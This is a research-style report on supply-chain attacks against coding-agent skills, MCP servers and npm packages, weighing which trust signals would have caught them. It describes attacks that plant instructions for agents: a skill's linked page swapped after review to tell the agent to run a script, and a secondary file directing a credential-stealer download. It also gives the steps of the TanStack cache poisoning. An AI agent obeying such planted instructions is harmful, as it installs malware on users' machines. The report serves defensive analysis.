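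Vercel describes a better system for Skills.sh. After each reported install, the system compares the skill's files with the last version it reviewed, and a language model rereads them if anything has changed. The model looks for things a user couldn't check by reading, such as disguised code or an unexplained download. Vercel tested the system on one malicious skill of its own, and the system caught it.

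The unnamed marketplace that Orca tested resembles Skills.sh, which also counts installs from usage reports and displays results from several outside scanners. If they are the same, Vercel's review either came after Orca's test or was separate from the audit results users saw. ClawHub avoids the problem for files by scanning the exact release it distributes, and a changed skill is a new release that gets a new scan.

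Neither approach can deal with harm that lies outside the files. AIR's landing-page skill told the agent to follow setup instructions on a web page AIR controlled. During the scans, the link led to Google's genuine documentation. Later, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. Every scanner AIR tried had passed the skill, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those built into the major marketplaces. Three weeks earlier, Trail of Bits had also got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector and Cisco's.

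Marketplaces also differ in how they respond to a bad result. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* announced audits by Gen, Socket and Snyk, and a plan to hide skills flagged as malicious from rankings and search. Users can still open hidden skills through a direct link, with a warning. Skills.sh removes a skill altogether only if it fails every partner's audit.

Removing only the skills that fail all three partner audits must catch very little. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on Skills.sh, including those of all three partners, and only 741 skills were flagged by three or more of them. So at most 741 skills could have failed all three partner audits, less than a tenth of those with a flag. Removing every skill with one flag would be worse, since most single flags are false alarms. But under the current rule, a malicious skill has to pass only one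 of the three audits to stay in the directory.

### The look-alike campaign of November 2026

On 26 November 2026, AIR described a campaign that combined several of these weaknesses. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) details the findings. Since July, an attacker had been publishing copies of popular skills and plugins for coding agents under names such as ponytail-improved, a copy of ponytail. The copies did everything the originals did, so users had little reason to suspect them.

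Each copy also carried a genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++ under a different name. When the updater ran, it loaded a malicious library from the same folder. The library weakened Windows' built-in antivirus and installed a program that steals passwords and login keys. Checking the updater's signature would not have revealed the problem, because the signature covered only that file.

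AIR counted 487 public repositories that still carried the malicious files on 26 November:

| Kind of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Forks of the malicious skills | 413 |
| A fake PC version of the game GTA VI, and its copies | 51 |
| Repositories of one honest developer, altered with a stolen token | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop applications | 3 |

In a test of whether origin predicts malice, the 487 are closer to one case than to 487. Bots made 50 of the 51 repositories connected with the fake game. The forks also show that banning an account has limits. The account that first published the skills was gone by November, but copies of them survived under other names and made up 85% of the total.

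One malicious skill was still listed on Skills.sh on 26 November, with three independent security audits marked as passed. Zahn also reports the listing in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*. According to IT之家, nobody had ever submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal, so any scanner that looked them up there would have found no record. AIR sells a competing service and has an interest in showing that other companies' audits fail, but the listing fits the pattern in its June test, in Orca's test, and in earlier comparisons in which scanners missed most new malicious skills.

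Checking whether the skill came from the original author's repository could have helped, because the "improved" copies came from elsewhere. ThreatRoundup recommends installing only from that repository and distrusting forks of unclear origin. Users have to know who the original author is, and a marketplace could help by showing which listing came first. Checking the folder's contents for a Windows program or library, which few skills need, would have flagged these copies whatever their names, stars or signatures.

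The third check is to look at a repository's recent changes. This might have exposed the honest developer's 20 repositories, which would have passed the first check because they really did belong to the original author. The second check would also have exposed them, since they contained the same program and library as the fake skills. One of the 20, learning-cmake, had a genuine owner, a genuine age and 3,300 genuine stars, more than the five repositories with suspect stars had combined.

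An official skill is as easy to copy as an amateur's. Novaknown reports that researchers at Cato Networks altered an Anthropic skill for making animated images so that it downloaded and ran ransomware.

### What each signal costs an attacker

The table below ranks the signals from easiest to hardest to fake. The reports give times for only some of them, so the rest are estimates.

| Signal | Money | Time | Main obstacle |
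|---|---|---|---|
| High install count | None | Less than a day | Fraud detection, where the marketplace has any |
| Reassuring name | None | Less than a day | Reserved prefixes, for ClawHub plugins |
| Clean scan result | Almost none | Until the first scan finishes | Fresh scans of every new version |
| Stars borrowed from a large repository | None | A few days | A maintainer has to accept the skill |
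| Account older than 14 days | None | Two weeks | Waiting |
| Abandoned account name | None | A search through thousands of repositories | Few names qualify |
| Established developer's own account or prefix | Unknown | Unknown | The attacker has to steal it |

Bought stars are missing from the ranking because their price is unknown. They probably belong near the top, since the attackers who bought them used them on throwaway repositories.

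The effort per malicious skill can be much lower than the table suggests, because an attacker can set up one account and publish many skills from it. The largest actor in the data from Liu, Chen and colleagues made 85. If one account waited 14 days and then published 85 skills, the wait would average about four hours per skill. A marketplace could increase the effort per skill by limiting how many skills a new account may publish in its first weeks.

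A single theft can also compromise many repositories at once. The token stolen in the November campaign gave the attacker 20, with the history their owner had built up over the years. Account age and a verified prefix are the hardest signals to fake from scratch, which makes accounts that have them more attractive to steal.

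## Whether any signal catches a trusted extension that turns bad

Somebody who takes over an account inherits its age, stars and verified name, so these signals can't distinguish the first bad release from the earlier good ones. Popularity may even increase the risk, because an attacker who can choose among accounts will usually prefer one whose releases reach millions of machines.

Documented takeovers of agent extensions are still rare, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary software packages.

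### What the signals showed the day before

In 2018 the npm package event-stream had roughly two million downloads a week and an author who no longer used it. A stranger offered to maintain it, and the author gave them publishing rights. The new maintainer added a dependency called flatmap-stream, and a later version of that dependency stole from users of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. The malicious version stayed on npm for about seven weeks, until a developer traced an odd warning message to the hidden code.

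XZ Utils is a compression library that most Linux systems include. Its only maintainer was short of time when somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. After about two years Jia Tan was making the releases, and on 24 February 2024 version 5.6.0 came out with code that opened a back door in remote login software. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer, and he reported the back door on 29 March, 34 days after the release.

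The attackers behind the Shai-Hulud worm, which hit npm in September 2025 and again in November, did not need such patience. When an infected package ran on a developer's machine, it collected publishing tokens and used them to release infected versions of the developer's other packages. According to Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026), the two waves and an earlier attack called s1ngularity compromised more than 1,300 npm packages.

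The largest takeovers of 2026 began with axios, a library that JavaScript programs use to call online services. It has over 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other packages depend on it. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the lead maintainer's account of how the attacker used a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting to gain access to the maintainer's computer. On 31 March the attacker published two versions that installed a remote-control program. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the security company Huntress saw the first infection 89 seconds later and confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among its customers. At its average rate, axios is downloaded about 1.8 million times in three hours, although an unknown share of those downloads would be for older versions.

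On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of libraries for building websites. One of the packages has more than 12.7 million weekly downloads, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* (2026). A well-known company's name did not prevent an attack either. Mascellino reported in June that attackers had put back doors in 32 packages under Red Hat's official npm prefix (*Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*, 2026).

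The ChainDrop worm followed on 4 August. Attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of the storage library keyv and used it to spread a program that steals login keys. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more than 430 affected packages, while Integrity360 (2026) counted 452 packages and 2,251 infected versions. Microsoft found that the packages belonged to multiple unrelated publishers.

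| Case | Signals the day before | Time until somebody found it |
|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | Old, popular, recently active again | About seven weeks |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Old, two maintainers, regular signed releases | 34 days |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Whatever each hijacked package had | About a day, for the first wave |
| axios, March 2026 | Very popular, several maintainers, two-factor login, trusted publishing on its main branch | Minutes |
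| TanStack, May 2026 | Popular, two-factor login, trusted publishing, build attestations | About 20 minutes |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | Very popular, build attestations | The same day |

Nothing in the middle column would have warned a careful user. In two cases the attacker improved a signal. Event-stream became active again after its new owner arrived, and XZ Utils went from one maintainer to two. A tool that raises scores for activity or additional maintainers would have scored both projects higher because of the attacker.

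A second maintainer helped end the axios attack. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) describes how the attacker used the stolen account to delete two public reports of the compromise. Another maintainer, DigitalBrainJS, couldn't shut out the stolen account because that account had higher permissions, so DigitalBrainJS contacted npm directly. npm removed the bad versions a little over three hours after the first one appeared.

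### When the attestation was missing

A release can differ from earlier ones even when the project's signals don't. In the axios case, npm's public record lists GitHub's build system as the publisher of version 1.14.0. For the malicious 1.14.1, it lists the maintainer's personal account, with no trusted publisher. The account's email address had also changed from Gmail to Proton. Only the account was genuine, and the attacker had bypassed the build system. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter about JavaScript, nevertheless describes the bad release's provenance as valid.

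pnpm's optional check, which refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than earlier ones, should therefore have blocked version 1.14.1. The second bad release, 0.30.4, is a harder case. It belonged to an older branch of axios that the maintainers still published with a stored token. A check that compared 0.30.4 only with that branch would have found nothing unusual. A check that compared it with every earlier release would have raised an alarm, but also on honest releases of the old branch.

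The warning can only work for projects that already publish with attestations. Only 17.5% of the hijacked packages in Santos-Grueiro's data did, so the warning could have flagged at most that share. It would have flagged fewer if some of the malicious releases had valid attestations, as many did in 2026.

The dependency that carried the harmful code was another warning sign. Axios 1.14.1 differed from 1.14.0 mainly by one added line, which required a package called plain-crypto-js. That package was about 18 hours old, and its name imitated the popular crypto-js. Its malicious version was 22 minutes old and had an install script. These traits are typical of throwaway malware. Although axios looked trustworthy, a rule against adding a day-old dependency in a minor update would have blocked this release.

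### When the attestation was valid

The TanStack attackers never stole a publishing token in advance. SLSA (2026), the project behind the build-record specification of the same name, describes how they got the official workflow to work for them:

1. They proposed a change to TanStack's code from their own copy of the repository. TanStack ran an automatic check on such proposals, and the check executed the attackers' code with the rights of the real repository.
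2. That code put tampered files into a cache, a store of files that later workflows reuse.
3. When TanStack's release workflow loaded the cache, the tampered files read the workflow's short-lived identity token from the machine's memory and published directly to npm.

The attestations were genuine and named the right repository, workflow and branch. VPNCentral's *TanStack npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack Targeting CI Credentials* notes that TanStack already used trusted publishing and two-factor login. With no stored tokens, the attackers had nothing to steal beforehand, but the workflow still had to hold a token at release.

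Some reports, including one by the developer news site devtake, said that the packages had met SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA disputes this. npm's attestations reach Level 2, which requires a hosted build system and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires that one build can't tamper with another's cache or reach the signing credentials, and SLSA argues that a system meeting it would have blocked this attack. That seems right for the cache and the token, but a stronger build system would not have stopped ChainDrop. In that attack, the attackers pushed their files straight to keyv's main branch and made a release, so GitHub correctly built and signed code that was already malicious.

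Valid attestations on malicious releases became common after that. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions in August, all with valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another such package in September.

Other facts about the releases could have raised an alarm. The table applies four checks to three of the attacks. Nobody ran these checks at the time, so the entries are inferences from how each attack worked.

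| Check | axios 1.14.1 | TanStack | keyv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the usual publishing record missing? | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Did the publishing workflow end in failure? | No workflow ran | Alarm | Probably no alarm |
| Does a clean rebuild from the recorded source differ? | No source on record | Alarm | No alarm |
| Did the change skip review? | The source never changed | No alarm | Alarm, if changes normally get a review |

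Both of TanStack's release workflows failed because a test step detected a problem, but the packages had already been published. According to SLSA, monitoring for releases from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes, although standard verification tools don't check for them.

Each of the last three checks would also flag many honest projects. Solarin and colleagues found that packages often fail a rebuild for ordinary reasons, and a developer who works alone has nobody to review changes. The checks are more useful for comparing a release with the same project's earlier releases. If a package has always rebuilt exactly and a new release doesn't, that release deserves a closer look, but a failed rebuild isn't a warning sign for a package that has never rebuilt exactly.

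The rebuild check would also have applied to XZ Utils. Jia Tan's signature on the release was valid, but part of the back door was only in the downloadable archive. Comparing the archive with the public source code would have revealed the extra file, though many projects of that kind routinely ship generated files that aren't in their source code.

### How long a bad release stays up

Release age works differently from the other signals because every version starts out new. A rule against new versions therefore delays good and bad releases alike instead of rejecting them. The rule can still help because bad releases tend to disappear quickly. A user who always waits a week avoids any bad release that someone else finds in that week, without having to identify it themselves.

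William Woodruff, a software security engineer, argued in November 2025 for waiting before installing new releases. In eight of the ten prominent attacks he examined from 2024 and 2025, the malicious release was detected in less than a week. Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, quotes his estimate that waiting would cut exposure by 80% to 90%.

With only ten attacks in the sample, eight out of ten is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 49% to 94%. The true share is probably lower than these known cases suggest, because the sample can't include an attack that has stayed hidden for two years.

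A much shorter wait is enough for the fastest attacks. The malicious axios versions were available for about three hours and the s1ngularity packages for about four. Datadog Security Labs calculates that a 12-hour wait would have stopped both from spreading, though it recommends a week. In Datadog's data, half of all organisations had used at least one dependency within a day of its release. Adventures in Nodeland reports that an OpenAI workflow for signing Mac applications downloaded the malicious axios because OpenAI had set no minimum release age, and OpenAI had to replace its signing certificates.

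A one-week wait would not have been enough for event-stream or XZ Utils because both attackers avoided immediately visible harm. Event-stream's hidden code acted only inside one wallet application, and the XZ back door did nothing unless the attacker connected. Datadog Security Labs expects more attackers to delay their harmful code as waiting becomes common. Waiting also does nothing against honest mistakes, which can go unnoticed for years.

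### Whether somebody has to install first

Paterson (2026) objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that waiting to install a new release only works because other people don't wait. Those who install immediately become unpaid testers, and when attackers hack them, everyone else learns to avoid the release. If everyone waited a week, Paterson argues, the attack would come to light a week later.

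Woodruff replies that security companies find the malware, since they earn money by detecting it first. The cases from 2026 mostly support him. Koi (2026) says that its scanner flagged both bad axios releases within minutes. In the TanStack case, an outside researcher filed a full technical report after about 20 minutes, and Socket telephoned the maintainers around the same time, according to devtake. An automatic monitor alerted Elastic Security Labs (2026) to ChainDrop. None of these detections depended on a victim noticing damage. The companies sell detection, so they have reason to advertise their speed, but the axios versions stayed up only briefly, which supports their claims.

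The two slow cases support Paterson's argument. The developer who traced the event-stream warning and the engineer who noticed slow logins were both using the software. If nobody had installed those releases, they would probably have gone undetected for longer. Scanners have improved since, but they are best at recognising code that downloads a program or collects passwords during installation, and neither attack did that.

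Paterson proposes that registries hold each release for several days before anyone can install it. During the wait, scanners and volunteers could examine the release, and the registry could notify the project's maintainers that it was coming. Debian, a Linux distribution, already holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing version, and much longer before a stable release. These waits limited the damage from the back door in XZ Utils, which reached Debian's test versions but not its stable one.

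Notifying maintainers would have only partly worked with axios. The attacker had changed the lead maintainer's email address and would have received that notice, but the other maintainers would have received theirs. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better than individual waiting but thinks it would be hard to introduce where developers are used to instant publishing. ClawHub now has a short queue because it holds each release until its scans finish.

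### Which tools wait by default

Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, surveyed the tools that install and update packages, and revised the list until at least August. Within six months, five JavaScript package managers added a setting to wait before installing new releases, starting with pnpm in September 2025. Python's three main installers, pip, uv and Poetry, now have one too, and Ruby's Bundler added one in June 2026. The Go, Composer (for PHP) and Dart projects are still discussing one.

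Defaults matter more than options because many people never change a setting. The table combines Nesbitt's survey with a list of defaults from JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours*. Dependabot and Renovate automatically propose updates to a project's dependencies.

| Tool | Default wait | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| npm | None | Users can set one |
| pnpm 11 and later | 1 day | Users can exempt packages |
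| Yarn 4, recent versions | 1 day | Users can exempt packages |
| Dependabot | 3 days | Security updates |
| Renovate, recommended settings | 3 days, for npm packages | Users can opt out |
| Snyk's automatic upgrades | 21 days | Users can't change it |
| VS Code extensions | 2 hours | New installations, manual updates and some large publishers |

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) notes that GitHub advertised Dependabot's cooldown setting, introduced in July 2025, both as a security measure and as a way to reduce the number of update notices.

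The one-day defaults would have covered the axios and s1ngularity attacks. The VS Code setting, which comes from the marketplace most like one for agent extensions, would have covered neither. It also exempts automatic updates from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI, the publishers an attacker would most like to impersonate.

Paterson points out that a developer who runs a single install command outside a configured project skips that project's wait. A coding agent that installs a package for a quick task could do the same, unless the user has set the wait for the whole machine. Security fixes need to be exempt from the wait because attackers start using known flaws quickly, but the exemption also lets through at once any malicious release that passes as a security fix.

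### Extensions that turned bad after clean versions

The best-known early case of a trusted agent extension turning malicious is the postmark-mcp server. Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, has an official MCP server whose code is on GitHub. In September 2025 somebody copied that code and uploaded it to npm as postmark-mcp. Versions up to 1.0.15 worked as they should, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the uploader controlled. Koi Security, which discovered the malicious code, estimated that the package was downloaded about 1,500 times a week.

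The day before the bad version came out, a user would have seen a familiar product name and a long row of clean releases. All of those releases came out within about two days, so the version count made the package look more established than it was. Koi published its finding roughly eight days after the bad version, so a seven-day wait would have ended just too early. Comparing the two versions would have shown the problem most directly, since a small update that adds an unknown email address is hard to explain.

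This was a planned betrayal by the extension's own publisher, and no account changed hands. The same is true of the copied skills that Zenity found on Skills.sh in August 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives a day-by-day account:

| Date in 2026 | What the attacker or marketplace did |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker set up a look-alike organisation and copied the whole repository of Paperclip, an AI tool |
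| 5 July | The copied skills, still harmless, appeared on Skills.sh, one with 2,264 installs |
| 6 July | The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository |
| 11 July | The attacker added harmful setup instructions in seven places, and the leading skill was eighth on the daily trending list |
| 2 August | Vercel and Microsoft removed the listings and repositories |

The main skill files described ordinary tasks. The harmful instructions were in a secondary file that agents opened only when they needed to install Paperclip. That file presented the attacker's repository as the only supported source and contained instructions to download and run a program that collected login keys.

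A publisher signal would have given a warning here. On 11 July the attacker had been publicly active on GitHub for nine days, and the organisation's name was the real one with "get" in front. Both facts were visible throughout, but Skills.sh ranks skills by installs, and the install count looked very good.

A seven-day waiting period would have failed. If it had started when the skills first appeared, it would have ended on 12 July, the day after they became harmful. If it had restarted with every change, it would have ended on 18 July, still 15 days before the removal.

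The same attacker had much less success on PyPI. On 13 July, the attacker uploaded a package containing a program for stealing login keys, and researchers reported it in under two hours. A second package, uploaded on 20 July, lasted less than an hour. The attacker released it through trusted publishing, using a harmless public repository as a decoy. The publishing workflow downloaded a file that the attacker had uploaded by hand and passed it to PyPI, so the trusted publisher was genuine, but the published code had never been in the visible source.

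The comparison covers only one attacker, but it is unusually clean because the packages and the skills sent stolen keys to the same server. Waiting one day before installing would have protected PyPI users from both packages, but waiting three weeks would not have protected anyone who installed the skills. Woodruff's argument that scanners find malicious releases assumes that somebody scans every new release closely and soon. That seems to be true of PyPI, but it wasn't true of Skills.sh in July 2026, where Zenity came across the skills only because it was analysing a large batch for a conference talk.

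### MCP servers that change under the same name

Zenity's case depended on an attacker who changed a skill after people had come to rely on it. Changes of this kind are ordinary in the official MCP registry. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the August 2026 census that had published more than one:

| Change between versions | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to description, packages or addresses | 4,547 | 51.1% |
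| A silent change, with the same identifiers but a new meaning or destination | about 3,610 | 40.6% |
| A rewritten description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| A remote address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

The 40.6% is less alarming than it sounds because it counts rewritten descriptions as silent changes, and about nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had one. Most of these rewrites presumably just improved the wording. The 370 servers that moved to another host are a greater concern. When a server moves, agents that already use it start sending their requests, along with any login keys, to a different machine, and the protocol doesn't notify the user. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of the moves were malicious and thinks most were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

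The changes also come quickly. Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days, and three-quarters had changed within 6.5 days, so a review at installation can be out of date the same day. Some early changes are probably authors correcting their first attempt, so a user who waits a week before installing a new server would avoid much of the early churn. Later changes would still arrive, with a median gap of one day between changed versions.

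In Kraishan's scan, servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding, a stronger association than any for upkeep or licences. Anyone can check for silent changes without reading code. But the serious findings are mostly careless settings, not signs of malice. The comparison also doesn't control for server size, and larger servers may both change more often and give the scanner more to find. Kraishan attributes both the silent changes and the serious findings to immature development habits.

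The census probably understates the problem, because none of the registry's 72,606 version records includes what a tool does or the description an agent reads before using it. A server can therefore rewrite its tools completely without any change appearing in the registry.

Kraishan recommends that the registry record tool descriptions and require the user's consent again when a server's host changes. Until then, the program that runs the agent could store each server's host and each package's digest, and alert the user when either changes. Alerts for host changes alone would affect 4.2% of these servers over eleven months, few enough that users might read them. Alerts for every silent change would affect ten times as many, and users would soon learn to dismiss them.

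### Checking a file, a server or a link

Checking an extension against its approved version works only if the outside content it relies on is also fixed. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a skill, demonstrated by the security company SafeDep in January 2026, whose script requires a package without naming a version. At review time the package is harmless or doesn't exist yet. The attacker then publishes a malicious version, and the next run of the script fetches it, although no file in the skill has changed. In June 2026 the security firm AIR showed that a web page an approved skill links to can also change after review, The Next Web reported.

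The table shows which of the checks from package registries still work for each way of delivering an extension.

| What the agent uses | Fix the version | Wait | Check an attestation | Scan the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copied file | Yes, by storing its digest | Yes, if the marketplace dates each version | Possible, but rare for skills | Yes |
| A package that the extension fetches when it runs | Yes, if somebody names an exact version | Yes, through the package manager's setting | Yes, where the registry supports it | Yes, for an exact version |
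| A remote server | Only its address and tool descriptions | No | No | Only its tool descriptions |
| A web page that the agent reads | Only by saving a copy | No | No | Only as it was on the day of the scan |

Copying the file gives the user the most control. A digest reveals any later change, and the old copy keeps working while others examine the new version. But fixes don't arrive automatically, so a user who never updates keeps every flaw in the copy. Pinning the package's version would have defeated SafeDep's demonstration, and a waiting period in the program that fetched the package would have defeated it for at least a few days.

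A waiting period for new versions depends on accurate dates, which skills on GitHub don't always have. Git, which stores the files, lets whoever makes a change choose its date. Nesbitt describes a related gap in Dependabot, which uses the date of the underlying change for some releases, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day wait. A marketplace can avoid both problems by recording when it first received each version, as package registries do.

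The operator of a remote server can replace its code for every user at once, so users can't stay on an old version or wait while others try the new one. A user can check that the server's address hasn't changed, and software can compare its current tool descriptions with the approved ones. But if postmark-mcp had been a remote server, it could have started copying emails without changing either. The damage is still limited by what the server receives, but an email tool has to receive the emails.
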